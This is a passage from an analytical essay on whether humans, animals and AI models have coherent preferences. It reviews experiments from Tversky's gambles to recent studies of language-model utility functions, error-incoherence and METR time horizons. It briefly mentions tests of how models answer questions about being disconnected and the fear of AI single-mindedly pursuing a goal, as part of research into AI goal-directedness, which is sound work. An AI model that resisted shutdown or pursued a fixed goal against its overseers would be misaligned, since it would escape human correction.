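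Millgram would reject this way of putting it, because he thinks people often have no standard for judging a new life until they have tried it for a while. This may well be how people come to value things, and it makes his case a good one for bounded agents. Nobody can foresee every occupation that might appear, and an agent stuck with a badly chosen goal cannot recover, whereas a person who is miserable making slide rules can leave. But the freedom to change goals would also let an agent abandon a good one because of a dull week. Which risk is greater depends on how often the original goals are mistaken and how reliable signals such as misery and boredom are. Designers could measure both in a world where occupations keep appearing and disappearing, by letting some agents revise their final goals and keeping others' goals fixed.

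## Are intelligent people and animals coherent?

People can change their aims, but their preferences may still be consistent at any one time. Chaosmage thinks that human decisions are very incoherent and that simpler creatures decide more coherently, which would suggest that coherence falls as intelligence rises. Psychologists, economists and biologists have tested how consistently people and animals choose, mostly by offering them the same choices many times.

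### Five gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences in a laboratory by offering Harvard students five gambles (*Intransitivity of Preferences*, 1969).

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

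The students saw each chance of winning as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so they couldn't calculate the average winnings exactly. Tversky expected some of them to take the bigger prize when the two chances looked about the same, and the better chance when the difference was obvious. Someone who does this chooses a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but also chooses e over a.

Eighteen students took a short preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weeks, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight included a cycle, and Tversky found the result statistically significant for five of them.

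Another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it might lead to circular preferences, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky thought people also do this outside the laboratory. His example is a customer who wants the simplest version of a car, for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a good radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth its small extra cost. The customer ends up with a car for $2,593, but would then rather have the simplest one than pay $504 for the extras.

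### Circular choices without circular preferences

A person's choices can be circular overall even if their preferences never are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive every day, because she always picks the place nearer to where she has just been teaching. Her choices are circular in total because she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, which changes her ranking.

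Preferences that vary in this way still have to obey a rule. If someone prefers *x* to *y* 90 per cent of the time, and *y* to *z* 90 per cent of the time, then both preferences must hold together at least 80 per cent of the time. They must therefore prefer *x* to *z* at least 80 per cent of the time. In general,

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1

The same reasoning applies to the Harvard student whose percentages were 75, 85, 80 and 85. The four opposite preferences held 25, 15, 20 and 15 per cent of the time, a total of 75 per cent. So for at least 25 per cent of the time none of them held, and the student must have preferred a to e. The student would therefore be expected to choose a at least 5 times out of 20, and did so 3 times. A difference of two choices could easily be chance.

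Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke the rule by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using modern equivalents of Tversky's gambles and two other sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. One of the 18 broke the rule by more than chance would explain, in two of the three sets. The test caught about three-quarters of the rule-breaking patterns that the researchers generated at random, so it was reasonably sensitive. *Risky decision making* reports that other attempts to replicate Tversky's result also failed, and that few of the people tested seemed to follow a rule like his.

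So there is little evidence that people often have circular preferences, or that they have fixed ones. The adviser's ranking changed because she was in a different building, though she still wanted a short walk. Nothing so obvious changed for the students, who were looking at the same five discs. They may have misjudged the discs slightly differently each time, or they may really have wanted different things. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might fit the results. The student who described his rule to Tversky passed their test, although that rule is circular.

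Transitivity is only one of the four axioms, and people break independence more readily. In a well-known experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 82 per cent of people preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility, and sets the utility of nothing at 0, this means that

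0.34·*u*(2,400) > 0.33·*u*(2,500)

But 83 per cent also preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, which implies the opposite preference. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so a coherent person would not switch. Chaosmage is therefore right that people are incoherent, though circular preferences aren't the best evidence for it.

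### Who is more consistent?

If intelligence made people less coherent, you might expect educated or thoughtful people to choose less consistently than others. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested a large sample of Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them and that each was equally likely to be chosen. Points in one account were usually cheaper than in the other, and the prices changed every round.

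Suppose someone has a budget of 100, and points cost 1 in account X and 2 in account Y. They spend it all on 20 points in X and 40 in Y. They could have bought 40 in X and 20 in Y for only 80, so they apparently prefer the first mixture. In the next round the prices are reversed, and they buy 40 in X and 20 in Y, although the first mixture would now have cost only 80. This implies that they prefer the second mixture, which contradicts their earlier choice. The contradiction would disappear if both budgets shrank from 100 to 80, so this person's consistency score is 0.8. Someone who never contradicts themselves scores 1.

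The 1,182 people who finished the experiment scored 0.881 on average, according to the 2013 version of the paper by Choi and colleagues. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though they had 50 rounds to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with more education scored 2.6 percentage points higher than people with less, and people with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than people with low incomes. The biggest difference was by age, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old.

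The researchers also had results for 467 people from a short test of whether they stop to think. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Scores on this test had a weak positive correlation of 0.193 with the consistency score, so either score accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

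Consistency was more closely related to wealth. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth for each one-standard-deviation increase in the consistency score of the person who managed their finances. The relationship hardly changed when the researchers controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, or how conscientious people said they were. They interpret the score as a sign of general decision-making ability, but the correlation could have another cause that they didn't measure.

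A high score doesn't always mean good decisions, either. Someone who puts every point into account X, even when points in Y are cheaper, never contradicts themselves and scores 1. Only 29 people did something like this almost every time, but many others sometimes put more points in the more expensive account. When the researchers also counted this as a mistake, the average score fell to 0.733. The main score also doesn't test independence, because people can pass without maximising expected utility.

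In this sample, the more educated and reflective people were more coherent, which is the opposite of chaosmage's trend. But the differences were small and only between members of one species.

### Raisins and slime

Regenwetter and colleagues also applied their test to an experiment by the biologist Tom Waite on wild gray jays, birds that store food for the winter. Twelve jays in Ontario could hop into either of two wire tubes to fetch raisins. There were three options:

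- a: one raisin, 28 cm inside the tube
- b: two raisins, 42 cm inside
- c: three raisins, 56 cm inside

Going further in probably seemed more dangerous to the jays. Each jay chose between each pair 50 times. On average, they chose a over b 71 per cent of the time and b over c 82 per cent of the time, but a over c only 48 per cent of the time. They seem to have thought one extra raisin wasn't worth going further in for, but two might be.

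One jay chose a over b 78 per cent of the time, b over c every time, and a over c 48 per cent of the time. If it always preferred b to c, and its preferences were transitive at every moment, it should have chosen a over c at least 78 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues found that four of the twelve jays broke the rule by more than chance would explain, as did one of their 18 students. This doesn't prove that jays are less coherent than students, because the jays chose 50 times between each pair and the students 20 times, so the test could detect smaller violations by the jays.

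Biologists also test whether adding a third option changes an animal's preference between the first two. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that if A is the favourite when B and C are both available, it should still be the favourite when only A and B are. Anyone who chooses from a single fixed ranking will satisfy this principle, which is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom about mixing lotteries. Shafir, Waite and Smith, in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that both honeybees and jays violate it, as people do.

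The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single huge cell with no brain that creeps towards food and avoids light. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, it consistently picks the better of two options when they differ in only one respect, such as how rich the food is or how bright the light is. In 2011 the biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave it options that differed in both respects, and its preferences between pairs were transitive. But according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose the best food much more often when Latty and Beekman added a third food that was worse than the other two. This suggests that slime moulds compare the available options with each other instead of giving each one a value of its own.

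Ant colonies can pass a test that people, jays and slime moulds fail. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that, in some situations, when colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choose a new nest, adding a third option doesn't change their choice between the other two.

### The wasp and the cricket

Oscar Cunningham's counterexample to chaosmage was the *Sphex* wasp, which is predictable but doesn't seem to weigh outcomes. It supposedly goes on inspecting its burrow forever if an experimenter keeps moving its paralysed cricket away from the entrance.

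*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces this account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and it inspected the burrow every time. Other wasps in the same colony did the same. But when he tried a second colony of the same species, the wasps learned to skip the inspection, some sooner than others. One took its cricket straight inside after two or three trials. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that repeated the inspection every time.

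Later writers left out the wasps that stopped. A popular science book of 1931 told the story of the forty trials, then added that the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham had seen a wasp drag its prey straight in after a few trials. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book, repeated only the part about the forty trials in 1963 and didn't mention Fabre. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made Wooldridge's version famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless, mechanical behaviour. Keijzer adds that in some cases the wasp has practical reasons for inspecting the burrow again.

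Cunningham's general point holds, because some of Fabre's wasps did repeat themselves for as long as he kept testing them. But a wasp that responds to the same situation in the same way forty times is very consistent, and nothing in the story suggests that its preferences are circular. Its behaviour only looks foolish if we assume that it wants to get the cricket into the burrow. The rule "inspect the burrow whenever the cricket is at the entrance" predicts its actions better than that goal does. The wasps that stopped repeating themselves after a few trials fit the assumed goal better, so even in this textbook example of rigid behaviour, some wasps can change their method.

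### When inconsistent choices are best

Choices can also look circular because the experimenter has left something out. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal getting food as fast as possible can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen because the food available now is a sign of what will be available soon. For example, an option may be about to disappear, or a better one may be about to return.

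For example, suppose a bird has five minutes left before dark. A berry provides 2 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, a beetle provides 5 and takes three minutes, and a nut provides 8 and takes five. The bird spends any time left over finding other food. It usually finds 1 unit a minute, but berries and nuts appear together only in rich woodland, where it finds 2 units a minute.

| Choice | Total for the first | Total for the second | Best |
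|---|---|---|---|
| Berry or beetle | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Beetle |
| Beetle or nut | 5 + 2 = 7 | 8 | Nut |
| Nut or berry | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 | Berry |

The bird takes the beetle over the berry, the nut over the beetle, and the berry over the nut. It is maximising a single quantity, the energy it gets before dark, though its choices would look circular to someone who recorded nothing else. A berry is worth more to the bird in rich woodland than elsewhere, because the bird can use the four minutes it saves to find more food. Hunger can have a similar effect, since a starving animal may need a quick meal that a well-fed one would ignore.

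*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post, argues that McNamara and colleagues' result shouldn't surprise careful theorists, because the available options themselves give information about the future. In principle, an experimenter can rule out this explanation by making sure that the options give no such information. But an animal can't know that it is in an experiment, so it may keep using a rule that works in the wild. The result therefore shows that circular choices can be optimal, but not whether the jays' choices were. A jay's rule for collecting raisins might help it find food in a forest, or it might just be a crude way of weighing food against danger.

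### Is there a utility function in the brain?

Even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't show that a brain contains a utility function as a working part. But in 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published evidence that monkeys' brains contain something like one. They recorded the activity of single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

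If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, researchers can assign the two amounts the same value. Some neurons fired more when the amount of one particular juice on offer had a higher value. Others responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they fired about equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple. In a second study, in 2008, the neurons' response to a juice generally didn't depend on what the other juice was. A fixed ranking would need values like these, which don't change with the alternatives.

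The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disagreed in 2021, arguing that the brain may not normally put options on a common scale of value. Researchers work out an option's value from the animal's choices, so the activity of cells involved in choosing is likely to correlate with that value whatever the cells' function. An animal can also learn directly what to do in each situation, without first working out what each option is worth. And people can use shortcuts that don't involve a total value. Tversky's student compared the chances of winning first and the prizes second, and never needed to decide what any gamble was worth.

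The recordings are good evidence that some cells track something very close to value when a monkey chooses between juices. But this falls far short of showing that a single scale covers juice, danger, company and everything else a monkey cares about. Hayden and Niv's alternative doesn't imply that animals are incoherent. A monkey that had learned a separate habit for every pair of juices could choose as consistently as one that calculated values, just as the commuter can take the fastest route out of habit.

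### Does incoherence help?

These experiments don't clearly rank species by coherence. Nobody has given wasps, jays, ant colonies and people the same test, and it would be hard to design one, because raisins in a tube and dollars on a disc make different demands. A survey that asked people to rank animals, humans and organisations by coherence avoids this problem but relies on respondents' impressions.

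More intelligent creatures have more opportunities to be inconsistent because they think about more things. Three options can form only one set of three, but ten can form 120 and a hundred can form 161,700. If a person and a cat were equally likely to have circular preferences over any three things, the person would have far more circular preferences in total. So people could seem less coherent than cats without being worse at making a given choice.

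Even if people were the least coherent animals, that wouldn't show that incoherence helps them, just as the number of people with back pain doesn't show that back pain helps them think. Incoherence might help, or it might be a drawback of something else that helps. Tversky's gambles show the difference fairly clearly. If three people each choose once between every pair of the five gambles, we can compare how much each can expect to lose by not always choosing the gamble with the higher average winnings.

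- The first always takes the bigger prize. This is perfectly consistent, and costs $1.86 over the ten choices.
- The second takes the bigger prize when the gambles are next to each other in the list, and the better chance otherwise. This is circular, and costs 37 cents.
- The third always takes the better chance. This is also consistent, and costs nothing.

The second person does better than the first because their rule leads to mistakes only when those mistakes do little harm. The third person shows that the circle itself doesn't make the rule good. Someone who compared only the first two might conclude that incoherence is beneficial.

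Tversky doubted that his students were irrational and defended them in a similar way. He argued that choosing between complicated options is hard, so people use approximations, which usually work well and fail mainly when someone designs the options to exploit them. On this view, the approximations help by saving effort, and the circular choices are a side effect. The students didn't seem to value these circular choices, since nearly all said afterwards that people's preferences are transitive and should be.

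## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Chaosmage had suggested much the same about animals. Sohl-Dickstein thinks many fears about AI assume the opposite, because they involve a superintelligent machine pursuing one goal far more single-mindedly than any person does. To test his theory, he asked a small group of scientists to rank animals, people, organisations and AI systems based on their impressions.

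Fourteen researchers took part in Sohl-Dickstein's study, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations to compare. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence (one person did two of these tasks). Nobody ranked it by both, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his theory. The people ranking coherence had to consider how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entry's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it was from "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

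The results agreed with the theory. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the more intelligent ones ranked as less coherent. AI models also ranked as much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. However, the researchers largely agreed about which things were intelligent but disagreed widely about which were coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that they understood the question differently, and describes the survey as a pilot.

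The people who ranked coherence may have been rating simplicity. Suppose a thirsty rat and a thirsty oak tree each have a lever that releases water. The rat may learn to press it and the oak won't, so the rat does more to get what it needs. But the oak's behaviour is much easier to describe, so someone ranking the two by impression could easily call the oak more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a similar doubt, suggesting that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but that we understand less of what crows do.

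Choosing famous organisations could also have produced the trend. Suppose half of all organisations are clever and half, independently, are well run, and nobody hears of those that are neither. Then all the badly run organisations on the list are clever, but only half of the well-run ones are. Clever organisations would seem to be worse run, even though cleverness and good management are unrelated among organisations as a whole.

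If the trend is real, less coherent agents may still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an agent achieves depends roughly on its abilities multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of ability that applies 90 per cent of them coherently achieves 9, while one with 100 units that applies half of them coherently achieves 50. The second agent would achieve even more if it were more coherent.

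### Three things called coherence

Researchers who study AI systems use the word "coherence" for at least three different things.

- Consistent preferences: the system's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.
- Repeatable errors: when the system fails at the same task several times, it fails in the same way.
- Sustained work: the system keeps working effectively towards the end of a long task.

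A courier can make repeatable errors, be good at sustained work, or have preferences that aren't circular, without having the other two traits. For example, a courier might take the same wrong turn every morning, or deliver two hundred parcels without losing track of the list. You can't infer from either whether the courier's preferences between day, evening and night shifts are circular.

Only consistent preferences bear directly on whether a system has a coherent utility function. Sustained work is evidence of complex, intelligent behaviour, though a system might manage it with either one goal or several motives. Repeatable errors are the least relevant of the three, but a study co-written by Sohl-Dickstein has drawn a lot of attention to them.

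### Do capable models repeat their mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its separate attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

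error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For example, suppose a model writes the same piece of software 30 times, and 24 of the versions pass a test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the error is 0.2. Bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80 per cent. If all 30 versions had failed, all of the error would have been bias and the error-incoherence would have been zero.

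The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and collected three attempts with each set.

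The clearest result was that variance made up more of a model's error on questions where it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because those questions also tended to be harder, the researchers compared attempts at the same question too. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual for that question had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate. When asked one of the questions about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

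Giving the models a larger reasoning budget made them slightly more coherent, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts worked better. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size. Averaging is practical for exam questions, but not for actions the model can take only once, such as sending an email.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest questions.

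Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Their systematic error shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the error that remained.

### A better system can score worse

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while both parts of the error fall.

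| System | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 75% |

The stronger system has a tenth as much error as the weaker one, and its attempts differ less from each other, but by this measure it is three times as incoherent.

For a single pass-or-fail test, the score follows directly from how often the system fails. If it fails a fraction *q* of the time, the error is *q*, bias² is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so

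error-incoherence = *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q* = 1 − *q*

This is the pass rate, so a model that fails a test less often gets a higher error-incoherence on that test, unless it stops failing altogether. That may explain some of the increase with model size. The result for reasoning length is harder to explain this way, because models did worse on the questions with long reasoning and their errors were still less repeatable.

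An online essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, criticised the first version of the paper for using the plain word "incoherence". The essay argued that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense, but that under the paper's definition, a rock or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent. It also objected that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. For instance, Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

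The essay's best point is that bias, or consistent error, can come from a lack of skill as well as from a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors as a sign of what a model pursuing the wrong goal would do, but the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked skill. Similarly, a child who always forgets to carry the one makes a consistent error without having a goal that conflicts with getting the sum right.

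One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of this, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author said the team hadn't studied how few errors models make or whether the errors within one attempt are related, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues replaced "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and now report an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. They still think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they call their results "a piece of evidence" for this.

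They also make a theoretical argument that bears on the formation claim. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and almost none of the possible systems of this kind optimise a fixed goal. So, they argue, we shouldn't expect AI to become an optimiser without considerable effort. The essay quotes Claude's reply that almost none of these systems can do arithmetic or write grammatical English either, but training produces systems that do both. Because developers don't choose systems at random, the rarity of optimisers among possible systems doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce one.

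This tells us little about utility functions, because how consistent a system's mistakes are doesn't show how consistent its goals are. For example, a chess player who wants only to win may lose every game through a different blunder.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems' preferences directly, using 500 outcomes they wrote, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".

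1. Show a model two outcomes and make it choose one. Repeat the question, and also swap the order of the options, to find out how often the model chooses each.
2. Fit a utility function to the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for some randomness. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)], where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.
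3. Use the fitted function to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

Across 23 models, the predictions became more accurate as the models became larger and more capable. Circular preferences also became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of such sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of three pairwise choices are circular.

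The researchers also tested properties other than transitivity. Larger models gave a lottery, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, a value closer to its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from simple calculations on the models' internal activity, though that evidence is open to the same doubt as the recordings of monkeys' neurons.

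This is the best evidence so far that training produces systems with consistent preferences. Most of the criticism concerns the forced choices.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries using a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, and GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o ranked the countries again. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave neutral answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the stated-preference questions, varying by model.

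A model can be indifferent and still coherent, since a utility function can give every country's people the same value. When forced to choose, GPT-4o may also reveal a slight preference, as when a guest says any colour of mug will do but always takes the blue one. But a slight preference is hard to reconcile with a ratio of ten to one. The answer "depends" is a bigger problem for the utility function, because it may mean that the model has no settled ranking. It may also mean that the question left out something important.

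### Does the ranking hold up?

A utility function that fits one set of choices well may not fit slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. If a model prefers protecting a forest to building a museum, and would rather protect the forest well than badly, it shouldn't choose the museum when the protection improves.

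They compared every step of 100 of these seven-step ladders with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. For each pairing of a ladder with an outcome, a model passed if it never chose a better step over that outcome less often than a worse step. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but they passed the test only 59.5 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the results varied with size and reasoning.

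| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size, as the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. Reasoning helped all three models and two of the three others tested with and without it, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. These gains are compatible with the finding that long reasoning goes with less repeatable errors, because reasoning can make a model's rankings more consistent even if its mistakes on a hard problem still differ from one attempt to the next.

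A model fails the test if it chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and a slightly better version 9 times. But it passes if it ignores the improvements completely, because the number of times it chooses each version then never falls. The highest score, 80.1 per cent, went to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the ladders and whose choices changed unusually little from one step to the next. These results cast doubt on the idea that coherence increases steadily with size, but I wouldn't use them to rank models.

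Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the inconsistencies were just noise, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose a model has one ranking and adds the same kind of random error to every outcome's value. If it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every test, seven models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

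In one set of dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several consistent rankings and use different ones at different times, like the adviser choosing where to meet her student. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemmas, describing GPT-OSS 20B's choices took the equivalent of nearly four rankings, but describing Gemma 4 31B's took only one.

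If that is right, "the model's utility function" may be an average of several, like a committee's. But several rankings don't have to mean several sets of values. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 14B a factual question, which of two American cities had the larger population, its choices also fitted about three different rankings. The researchers' 80 per cent rule also doesn't apply exactly to Mazeika and colleagues' method, which lets some outcomes have a wider spread than others. Such a model can break the rule without having circular preferences, although it can't explain the example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

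Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what other people want. If someone would pay $20 for an umbrella and $15 for a hat, they should pay $5 to swap the hat for the umbrella. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models for estimates like these and found that no single utility function reproduced the answers accurately. This matters to companies that use such estimates to make decisions for customers, but it isn't evidence about the models' own preferences.

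### Do the preferences affect what models do?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. The paper then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred.

Each model wrote essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures. The instructions said that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. AI judges compared work done for a top-third outcome with work done for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which. The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

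The models could have done better, because telling them to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. The sponsor also affected their work. When the sponsor supported something harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor.

A coherent agent can have reasons to ignore an incentive. A surgeon may operate equally carefully on patients she likes and dislikes because she cares more about doing her job properly than about who benefits. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But if these models used the fitted utilities to make decisions, you would expect at least a small effect somewhere in 8,400 comparisons. The utilities seem to describe how models answer a particular kind of question much better than they explain the models' other behaviour.

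The formation claim is therefore weaker than it was before 2025, but still plausible. If training gave models only unrelated habits, their choices between hundreds of outcomes would be unlikely to fit one ranking so well. However, strong coherence also requires the ranking to guide behaviour, and there is little evidence that it does.

### Longer and longer tasks

AI systems have improved much more clearly at sustained work. The research organisation METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of nearly two hours.

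In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, and the best models' time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. As of October 2026, METR's list had no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the best models can probably manage longer tasks. However, when reviewers checked tasks longer than eight hours, they rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes.

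A model can complete longer tasks while its errors become less repeatable. For example, a model that completes 90 out of 100 day-long tasks, and fails each of the other ten in a new way every time it tries, is very good at sustained work but has high error-incoherence. A commenter on the essay about the "Hot Mess" paper distinguishes "relative coherence", which is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, from "absolute coherence", which is how much the agent can put together at all. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now. Sohl-Dickstein's respondents may have been rating relative coherence, while METR's tasks come closer to measuring absolute coherence.

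To finish a 12-hour task, a model has to make its later steps serve the same end as its earlier ones, so during the task it acts much like an agent with a consistent goal. But the goal comes from the person who set the task, and it changes with the next request. A model that repairs a database on Monday and translates a novel on Tuesday may have a lasting aim, such as doing what people ask, or it may have no aim that outlasts the task. Its time horizon would be the same either way, so researchers would need a different test. They could let models divide their time between several projects, without saying which matters most, and see whether the models make the same trade-offs from week to week.

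## Would an agent with conflicting motives make itself coherent?

Even if training rarely produces strongly coherent agents, those it does produce might become so later by revising their own motives, or more consistent rivals might displace them. Defenders of the formation claim deny this too. They think an intelligent agent with conflicting motives would have good reasons to keep many of those motives. Critics think the conflicts would do the agent too much harm.

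### Values learned from experience

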